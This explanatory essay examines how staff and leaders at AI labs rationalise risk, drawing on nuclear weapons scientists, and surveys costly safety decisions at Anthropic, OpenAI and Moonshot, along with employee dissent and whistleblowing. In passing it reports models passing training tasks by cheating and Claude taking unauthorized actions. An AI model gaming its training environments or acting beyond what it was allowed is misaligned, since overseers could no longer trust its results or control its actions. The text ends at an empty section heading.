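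All the signers worked in Chicago, where the laboratory had finished most of its main task, while Los Alamos was rushing to complete the bomb. With less urgent work, the Chicago scientists may have had more time to think about its consequences. Szilard did send an earlier version of the petition to colleagues at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he argued that if project scientists kept silent, they would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis.

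### How a weapons laboratory sustained its purpose

Fear of a German bomb had justified a few years' work, but the next generation of weapons scientists needed a reason that could justify a whole career. In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former antinuclear activist, moved to Livermore, California, to study the staff of one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson explains that he had no security clearance, so he couldn't watch the scientists work. Instead he interviewed dozens of them, shared houses with lab employees, went to their churches and joined a baseball team. His first contact gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. This method probably overrepresents people who were comfortable talking about their work.

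Most of the scientists Gusterson got to know were liberals, not the right-wing nationalists he had expected, and about 70 percent were active Christians. They said they had come for the equipment, the teamwork and the relaxed atmosphere. They also believed that their weapons prevented war by deterring attack and that nobody would ever use them, so some thought their work was more ethical than making napalm or land mines, which did kill people.

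In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, Gusterson told Dreifus (2002) about a nuclear scientist who had protested against the Vietnam War as a student and then finished his doctorate when physics jobs were scarce. He decided that conventional weapons would kill people but nuclear weapons would save lives. That belief was convenient for someone who needed a job, but it may still have been correct.

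Secrecy protected such beliefs from argument. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites*, reproduced in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson describes how secrecy set scientists apart as a privileged elite, encouraged loyalty to the group and taught them to watch their own behaviour. They couldn't discuss their projects even with their spouses, and they didn't discuss ethics much with each other. One scientist after another told Gusterson he was lucky to have found them because, unlike their colleagues, they thought about the ethics of the work. A scientist with doubts could easily have believed that no colleague shared them.

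Secrecy also made it harder to leave. Debra Rosenthal, who studied the laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia, found that scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, so the longer they stayed, the less they could show another employer.

Designers spent up to 18 months preparing a nuclear test, sometimes working 80 hours a week. Gusterson told Caldicott, a physician and antinuclear campaigner, in an interview that this bonded teams closely. He also thinks a successful test reassured the designers that people could control the weapons. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) quotes his description of the tests as a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. But a test could show only that designers understood how a bomb would explode, not whether a government would one day use it.

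Direct experience could weaken these justifications. One scientist who saw a nuclear explosion above ground was so frightened that he wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on such weapons. Most of his younger colleagues never saw one, because testing had moved underground. They watched needles flicker in a control room, called the bomb a "device" and spoke of people being "carbonized" rather than burned to death.

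Gusterson himself used to have nightmares about nuclear war, but they stopped during his years among the scientists, although he had no job at the laboratory to protect. He attributed the change to absorbing the scientists' sense of ease, though the end of the Cold War may also have helped. Researchers who are worried about AI when they join a lab could similarly become less afraid without learning anything new about the danger.

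Livermore's views on testing changed even more abruptly. During the 1980s its managers insisted that they could not be sure old weapons would work without nuclear tests, though Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, publicly disagreed. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and the following year one of the laboratory directors offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the government kept providing the same resources. Gusterson recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that within a decade Livermore built a staff consensus around the opposite of its old position.

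The money bought powerful computers and lasers, so the staff had some new reasons for confidence. But under both the old view and the new one, the country needed Livermore and its budget. Kidder had wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies, and he later criticised the new programme too.

Staff at today's weapons laboratories still repeat the case for deterrence in very similar words, according to Scoles (2025). Scoles points out that nobody can test it, because nobody can rerun history without the bomb. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could be because deterrence works or because the world has been lucky. MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who opposed the weapons, complained that Gusterson described competing beliefs without judging which was right. Gusterson's research can explain why the scientists found their belief easy to hold, but it can't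 show whether deterrence works.

### Loyalty, self-interest and past good deeds

*Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence in a way that protects what one wants to believe, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose a researcher reads ten equally reliable reports about a new model, five reassuring and five alarming. She accepts the reassuring ones but checks the alarming ones carefully and finds real flaws in three. This leaves five reports in favour of a launch and two against. Each rejection was fair, but equally careful checks would probably have eliminated three of the reassuring reports too.

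Psychologists have also studied people who do wrong to benefit their employer, for example by lying to customers or destroying documents. In two field studies reported in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) expected more of this behaviour from employees who identified strongly with their organisation.

BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* reports that the employees more likely to misbehave both identified with their company and believed strongly in reciprocity, the belief that a company that treats them well deserves something in return. In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham suggest that loyal people may overlook the moral side of their actions, which they call *neutralization*. Generous pay and admired colleagues could make AI researchers feel they owe their lab something, but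 surveys like these can't show that loyalty causes misconduct.

Later research found that, on average, people who identify more strongly with their employer are modestly more likely to act unethically on its behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples with 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of .188. At that strength, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average identification would also be above average in unethical behaviour for their employer, compared with 50 if there were no link.

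Self-interest seems to matter more. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that these acts correlated on average at .33 with measures related to self-interest and .09 with measures related to helping others. An employee who hides a fault to protect the company may also be protecting a bonus. At a frontier lab, employees' shares may therefore distort their judgement more than their devotion to the mission does.

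These studies concern loyalty to an employer, which isn't the same as belief in a cause. Someone who cares deeply about AI safety might be less willing than others to cover up a failed test for their lab. The studies also concern acts that most people would call wrong, so they are more relevant to playing down a dangerous test result than to building the next model, which many researchers sincerely think is right.

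Moral licensing is one explanation for why workers shirked more when their employer supported a good cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. In a well-known 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked people to choose the best of five job applicants. For some participants, the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man. These participants were later more willing to say that a different job suited men or white people better, as if they had already proved they weren't prejudiced.

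The first meta-analysis of moral licensing found an average effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about 62 percent of people who had not just done something good would behave better than the average person who had. But later estimates that corrected for journals' tendency to favour positive results ranged from −0.05 to 0.18.

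Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the Monin and Miller experiment with 932 people. The effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08) when the later question concerned race. When it concerned gender, the effect reversed (−0.50 to −0.38), so people who had been able to choose a woman showed less preference for men.

Moral licensing may depend on being watched. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect size was 0.51 when somebody was watching and about zero when nobody was. They concluded that people take advantage of a good reputation with others. However, the experiments with and without observers may have differed in other ways, and none of this research involved a decision comparable to launching a dangerous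 technology.

So there is little support for the idea that safety researchers privately feel entitled to take risks because they have done good work. A lab with a public reputation for caution has more reason to worry, because its staff may expect outsiders to forgive a lapse.

How people feel about an earlier lapse may also affect whether they justify another. Zou, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, reviewed 34 studies and found that employees who felt proud after acting unethically for their employer tended to excuse further misconduct, while those who felt guilty tended to make amends.

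### Telling confidence from rationalisation

In October 2026 Vendrov, the former Anthropic employee, compared the company's founders with the Los Alamos physicists. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, he argued that Anthropic does whatever increases its power, as long as this doesn't make it look like the bad guys, or at least not worse than Altman. He meant how the company looks to itself as well as to others, and he acknowledged that it makes serious sacrifices and that many people there sincerely pursue the good. Rosenthal had heard nuclear weapons scientists say "we are the good guys", according to an extract from *Nuclear Rites* published by LASG.

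Being better than a reckless rival is a low standard, and staff can keep meeting it while their own conduct gets worse. But sometimes one side really is better. The scientists who feared a Nazi bomb in 1942 were right that it would have been a disaster.

Two former Anthropic employees have noticed biased reasoning in themselves. Zarkesh recognised it after leaving, and Vendrov wrote that a mixture of fear and greed had paralysed him while he worked there. These admissions deserve some weight because they are embarrassing. But people who leave also have a decision to justify, and Vendrov, writing about three years after he left, was partly imagining what the founders thought.

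Since both sides have motives, it is more useful to look at how their reasoning changes over time. A group may be rationalising if its reasons for continuing keep changing while its conclusion never does. The atomic scientists had one reason to continue while Germany was a threat and another when only Japan was still fighting. A single change like this proves little, because circumstances change. Repeated changes are more suspicious if the group quickly replaces every reason that fails and never stops the work.

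Researchers can also ask whether they would accept their own argument from someone else. Gusterson found that most Livermore scientists trusted Western countries with nuclear weapons but thought it would be unethical to work on them in Iran or North Korea. There may be good reasons for this distinction, but people should be able to state them in terms an outsider could check. If staff at three AI labs each think their own lab is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong.

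A condition for stopping is most useful if people write it down before they know whether it will apply to them. It should specify an observable trigger and what will happen when it is met, and the decision should belong to somebody who won't lose money by stopping. "We will halt training if outside testers can get the model to help build a biological weapon, and resume when they confirm a fix" is much harder to reinterpret under pressure than "We will stop if this becomes too dangerous", which doesn't specify what counts as too dangerous or who decides. OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project was weaker in this respect, because it didn't specify who would judge whether a rival qualified.

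Conditions can also be mistaken, so changing one isn't proof of bad faith. The important question is whether the reason for the change is new. Anthropic cited competition and a lack of regulation when it dropped its pledge to stop training. The competition was predictable when Anthropic made the pledge, but the lack of regulation was perhaps less so. A condition that nothing has yet triggered is weak evidence about a lab, because keeping it has required no sacrifice.

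Predictions with specific dates are another useful check. The former director of Livermore's giant laser facility predicted that it would get more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put in by late 2012, but this didn't happen until December 2022. A frontier lab that justifies a launch by saying that rivals are three months behind could record that estimate and later compare it with how long the rivals took to catch up. If the lab repeatedly underestimated its lead, it would have had more time for safety work than it claimed.

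Stopping conditions set in advance are of little use if the people who should act on them can't tell whether they have been met. Rotblat knew by the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, while scientists in Chicago were still afraid of a German bomb the following spring. AI researchers can see their own lab's test results but usually have to guess what rivals have built and not released. A stopping condition based on what their own model can do is therefore easier to apply than one based on who is ahead.

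## What labs did when safety had a price

Nobody can tell whether a lab will keep a promise to stop until keeping it means giving something up. Research papers and public warnings are weaker evidence of a lab's commitment to safety, because they can also help it attract staff, customers and sympathetic lawmakers. Several labs have made decisions that seemed likely to lose them money, speed or standing, and some have reversed earlier ones. For each decision, it helps to ask what the lab gave up, who decided, whether staff beliefs had a documented influence, and whether the decision lasted.

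### The Pentagon's terms

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. It did not object to military work in general. In a statement on the dispute, it said it had supported American forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks.

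According to 3DTested's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*, the department gave Anthropic until a Friday to agree or lose a $200 million contract, and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said in February 2026 he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the department went ahead with the designation.

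The contract was the smaller part of the loss. At the revenue per employee that Anthropic later reported, about thirty employees bring in $200 million a year. The designation threatened far more, because Pete Hegseth, the department's head, implied that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic answered that he had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban, but nervous customers might not wait for a court to agree. According to Nolan, the company warned investors in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

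The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Anthropic said in its March statement that even OpenAI later called the announcement confusing, so it is hard to compare the terms the two companies accepted. In the same statement, Amodei apologised for a leaked internal post he had written on the day of the order, but he kept both exceptions.

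Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is the clearest case of a frontier lab accepting a serious loss instead of crossing a line it had drawn. Staff at AI labs wrote letters about the dispute, but Amodei made the company's case. It probably helped that the two exceptions were specific rules rather than a general belief, so nobody had to work out what making AI go well required. However, Anthropic could refuse without slowing its research, so the episode is weaker evidence of what it would do when caution threatens its lead.

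### Six weeks

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he now supported slowing down. He thought it would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens in the preceding months. It had already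 held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead if it stopped completely for that long. Anthropic, however, kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some but far from all of the delay.

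Anthropic's pause may have cost shareholders nothing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which would be more than $120 billion at the company's value on its first day of trading. The rise may have had other causes, such as that weekend's rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic. Still, employees who own shares did not have to choose between caution and their own wealth that day. The company could also afford to wait, having just raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

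One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since a lab that has just finished a large training run might spend the next few weeks refining the result anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the lab would probably expose it. Karpf (2026) had raised a different doubt in September, noting in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it. That is a good reason to be suspicious of a limit on every lab, which would protect the leader, but a weaker reason to doubt a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself.

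In October Anthropic had told investors that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, so a month later it was doing more than it had said it would. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, which is less than it wants the law to require.

Some earlier steps attracted less attention. In April, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks models train on, for about a month. Staff found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments, including some that a model could pass by cheating. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features.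 Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a lab will protect measurable output such as features and training runs, so giving some of it up is meaningful. But faulty practice tasks also produce worse models, and poor security exposes a lab's most valuable property, so a company with no safety mission might well have done the same.

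### Letting outsiders in

In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

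Anthropic can still withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. That is a real safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

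The arrangement has already exposed Anthropic to criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to reach that conclusion, which suggests the company was not looking only for praise.

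Anthropic is also spending money on outside evaluation. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit like METR to stay on good terms with a leading AI supplier.

### OpenAI's secrets and Moonshot's hacking score

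OpenAI gave away information when it published its models' perplexity losses, because rivals can use a series of these figures to see how fast a lab's models are improving. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that a model typically gives to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. If that probability is one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

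Zarkesh points out that OpenAI published its figures with no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Anthropic did so soon afterwards, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn its figures, as it could a pledge, if no one had followed. The figures are a crude measure of danger, because later training and safeguards affect what a model does with its abilities. Zarkesh does not suggest that OpenAI's staff had pressed for the disclosure.

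Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gave up some capability to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would have made with that material.

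A model that scores 81 percent is still competent at hacking. But Moonshot lets anyone download its models, and users can then run them without the company's filters or retrain them not to refuse. Teaching a model what it never learned takes more data, money and skill, so removing the material from the training data was one of the few precautions likely to keep working after release.

Moonshot did this without a well-known safety mission. Ordinary concern about misuse could explain its decision, as could worry about how governments would react to a model that made hacking easy.

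### The pledge to pause

In the month it lost its government business, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and the company was to pause if they were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares that policy with the version that replaced it on February 24, 2026.

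Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But it turned some stronger safeguards, including security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also changed the point at which a model's ability to do AI research would trigger new duties. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company no longer promises to give that explanation when a model reaches the threshold.

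Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model has reached a dangerous level will halt a very expensive project, the people interpreting a borderline test have a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, but they came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund prefer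 an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months why it thinks it can proceed.

This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it makes the old one look worse. Many people had believed that the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that people had made important decisions based on the company's promises. The pledge did have some effect while it lasted. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has stressed how much effort went into the safeguards that the old one required.

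The new policy also changes who has to move first. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will add more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In the policy, Anthropic calls these "competitor-contingent commitments". If two labs both follow this rule and neither is clearly ahead, neither has to add anything. If one adopts the stronger safeguards anyway, the other has to follow. Promises to match competitors therefore depend on some lab committing to stronger safeguards unconditionally, or on a law requiring them.

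The safety mission therefore played a documented part in this decision, but as an argument for less restraint.

### Other retreats

Many business customers want *zero data retention*, which means an AI company does not store their prompts or its models' answers. Without those records, the company is less likely to notice someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic decided to drop the arrangement and then reversed its decision, which Zarkesh cites as an example of safety giving way to competition. The reversal also had some merit, since a hospital or a law firm may have good reasons not to let anyone store its data. The reversal is weaker evidence of abandoned principles than the end of the pause pledge, but it suggests that Anthropic found it harder to impose a precaution on ordinary customers than to refuse the Pentagon.

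OpenAI and Google have also retreated from safety commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, a provision similar to Anthropic's old escape clause.

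In 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, when Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic, by contrast, lost its federal business a year later because it held to similar limits.

The three companies look more alike on slowing down for safety. All of them, including Anthropic despite its strong safety mission, loosened written commitments between February 2025 and February 2026, and each referred to competition from other companies or countries.

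### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in advanced AI development, regularly publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
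|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The companies that talk most about safety did best on the index, but the index partly measures how much they say about it. Several indicators are based on whether a company has published a document, such as a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Publishing these documents is useful because outsiders can then hold the company to them, but it requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model.

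Published policy can also be a poor guide to conduct. In December 2025, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause that the company dropped less than three months later. Readers of its October 2026 prospectus would not have expected it to delay a training run on its own. Moonshot was not among the eight companies, so its precautions could not have affected the comparison.

The grades also predate the Pentagon dispute, the embedded evaluators and the delayed training run. An index based on conduct would need to record what each company gave up and check a year later whether it had kept to its decision. METR's evaluators see much more of how a company behaves, but readers can't use their reports to rank labs unless several labs give METR similar access.

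### How much the mission explains

| Decision | What the company gave up | Who decided | Documented part played by staff belief | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract and other federal business | Leaders, with Amodei as spokesman | Staff wrote letters, with no known effect on the decision | Yes, still in court |
| Anthropic embeds evaluators | Some secrecy and control | Leaders | Many staff had signed the July letter on slowing AI | Began in October 2026 |
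| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, and more than 100 people's capability work | Leaders | Many staff had signed the July letter | Until January at least |
| OpenAI publishes perplexity losses | A trade secret | Leaders | None known | Cannot be undone |
| Moonshot removes hacking material | 9.5 points on a test | Leaders | None known | Built into that model |
| Anthropic pledges to pause | Freedom to continue without set safeguards | Leaders | Belief that staying ahead serves safety was a reason for ending it | September 2023 to February 2026 |
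| Anthropic drops zero data retention | Convenience for customers, and perhaps sales | Leaders | None known | No |

Anthropic has the longest public record of costly precautions. Amodei added others in his exchange with Nathan Calvin, such as strong filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

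Anthropic's restraint is on record partly because the company publicises it and journalists ask about it. Google DeepMind or Meta may have shelved projects for safety reasons without telling anyone, but public examples of either giving up a comparable amount of time or money are hard to find. Besides its perplexity figures, OpenAI's record includes a response to its own security incidents. According to Fortune (2026), it installed monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

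Some of what labs now have in common comes from law. Williams and Freund note that the companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, so having a framework is no longer strong evidence of a company's convictions. In the Pentagon dispute, however, the government used its legal powers to punish a lab for showing restraint.

Anthropic's reputation gives it a reason for caution even when its leaders' convictions do not. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and it announced the delay eleven days later. A company known for its safety mission has more to lose by appearing careless, so the mission could restrain even leaders who cared only about the brand. Those leaders would have less reason to be careful about anything outsiders could not see.

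Leadership is the easiest influence to identify. Amodei personally explained the refusal, the evaluators and the delay, and the prospectus lists his reputation among the risks to the business. He may have found these decisions easier because he expected his staff to support them, but the public record does not show employees changing any of them. If leaders matter this much, a lab's conduct could change quickly under a different chief executive, even if the staff's beliefs stayed the same.

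Conviction probably explains part of the difference between Anthropic and its rivals, most clearly in the Pentagon dispute, where giving way would have been much easier. Conviction explains less when caution would let rivals get ahead, because people who believe in the mission can disagree about which choice serves it.

The delayed training run will provide more evidence in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks if, by then, a rival had taken the lead and investors had begun to object.

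## Speaking up, closing ranks and resigning

Leaders made the costly safety decisions at frontier labs, and outsiders can't tell how much staff influenced those decisions. Employees who think their lab is making a mistake can argue, leave or go along with it. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse.

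In Hirschman's terms, *exit* means leaving an organisation, and *voice* means trying to change it from within by complaining, arguing or organising. *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest.

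Loyalty can make people more likely to speak up, because those who don't want to leave have a reason to fix what is wrong, but it can also keep them quiet. Hirschman took an example from James Thomson, a former official who described how people in the US government who doubted the Vietnam War behaved. Many kept quiet to save their influence for a more important argument later. Colleagues treated those who did speak up as resident sceptics, listened politely and carried on as before, satisfied that they had heard both sides.

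Unlike a railway customer who solves the problem by switching to a lorry, a researcher who resigns because AI might kill everyone is in as much danger as before. Hirschman saw that people in this position may stay longer as things get worse, because they think leaving would do further damage. A safety mission could therefore keep researchers at a lab when they are most worried.

### Five days at OpenAI

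On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had long stressed the difficulty of making AI safe. Fortune (2025) repeated reports that he had been a driving force behind the dismissal.

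Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job. On Monday, OpenAI staff published a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. About 500 of some 770 employees had signed when it appeared, and more than 700 had by that evening. Sutskever, who now regretted his part in the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and all but one of its members left.

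People could have signed for several reasons, so the signatures may not show whether people at a lab follow their colleagues or their mission.

| Possible motive | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to colleagues | Teams sign together and go wherever the others go | Nearly everyone signed, but employees told Business Insider that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft |
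| Belief that the board was guarding the safety mission | Safety staff side with the board, or wait for its reasons | Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, called on the board to resign |
| Belief that OpenAI itself serves the mission | Staff try to save the company | In the letter, they praised its safety work and accused the board of being willing to destroy it |
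| Money | Those with the most valuable shares push hardest | Long-serving staff reportedly organised the letter while a sale of employees' shares was pending |
| Peer pressure | People sign faster as refusing becomes more conspicuous | More than 200 added their names within the day, and some employees reported late-night calls urging them to sign |

A planned share sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and his dismissal put the deal in doubt. The sale went ahead after he returned.

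The final number of signatures is also a poor measure of conviction. The first people to sign risked their jobs if nobody joined them. Once 600 colleagues had signed, it was riskier to refuse, because a holdout would have to keep working with them under a chief executive who could read the list. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that some employees had feared retaliation and that many believed the company would collapse unless Altman returned.

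The staff also did not have to choose between Altman and a particular precaution. The board barely explained his firing that weekend, and a law firm's review in 2024 concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but employees could not have weighed that when they signed.

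Comparing signatures by team, job and the value of each person's shares would help separate these motives, but nobody has published those figures. The letter does show that people can believe in the same mission and still disagree about whom to trust with it, since both the board and the staff appealed to OpenAI's duty to humanity.

The episode also shows how much power employees have when they act together. Nearly all the lab's staff threatened to leave together, and they overturned the board's decision in less than a week without anyone having to leave. No frontier lab's employees are known to have used a threat on that scale to obtain a safety measure.

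### Leaving one at a time

Within six months Sutskever and Leike had both left OpenAI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of highly capable AI, and that only about 16 remained by August. He said the departures weren't coordinated and described people "individually giving up". They attracted attention, but OpenAI could deal with each one separately. This resembles what happened to the Nigerian railways.

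Many former OpenAI employees could not criticise the company freely. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from ever disparaging the company and from mentioning the agreement. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would drop the terms. So the silence of people who left OpenAI before then is not evidence that they were content.

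Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that this conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic would remove the clauses and not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Less is publicly known about Google DeepMind. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of its British staff had contracts that could keep them from joining a rival for up to a year, on full pay. This restriction doesn't stop them from speaking up.

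In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to punish staff for criticism about risk, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and to let staff go public if other routes failed.

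The letter was about the right to disclose dangers but did not disclose any. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expressed sympathy for people who warn of problems that have not happened yet, but found that talk of AI safety had begun to feel tedious while chatbots' failures were more funny than frightening. That doubt is natural, but it is hard for employees to answer, because a warning without details persuades few people and adding details may break a confidentiality agreement.

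California's SB 53 has eased this problem since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. A researcher who trains models may not qualify. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it doesn't give anyone a right to publish a lab's secrets.

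### Three resignations in 2026

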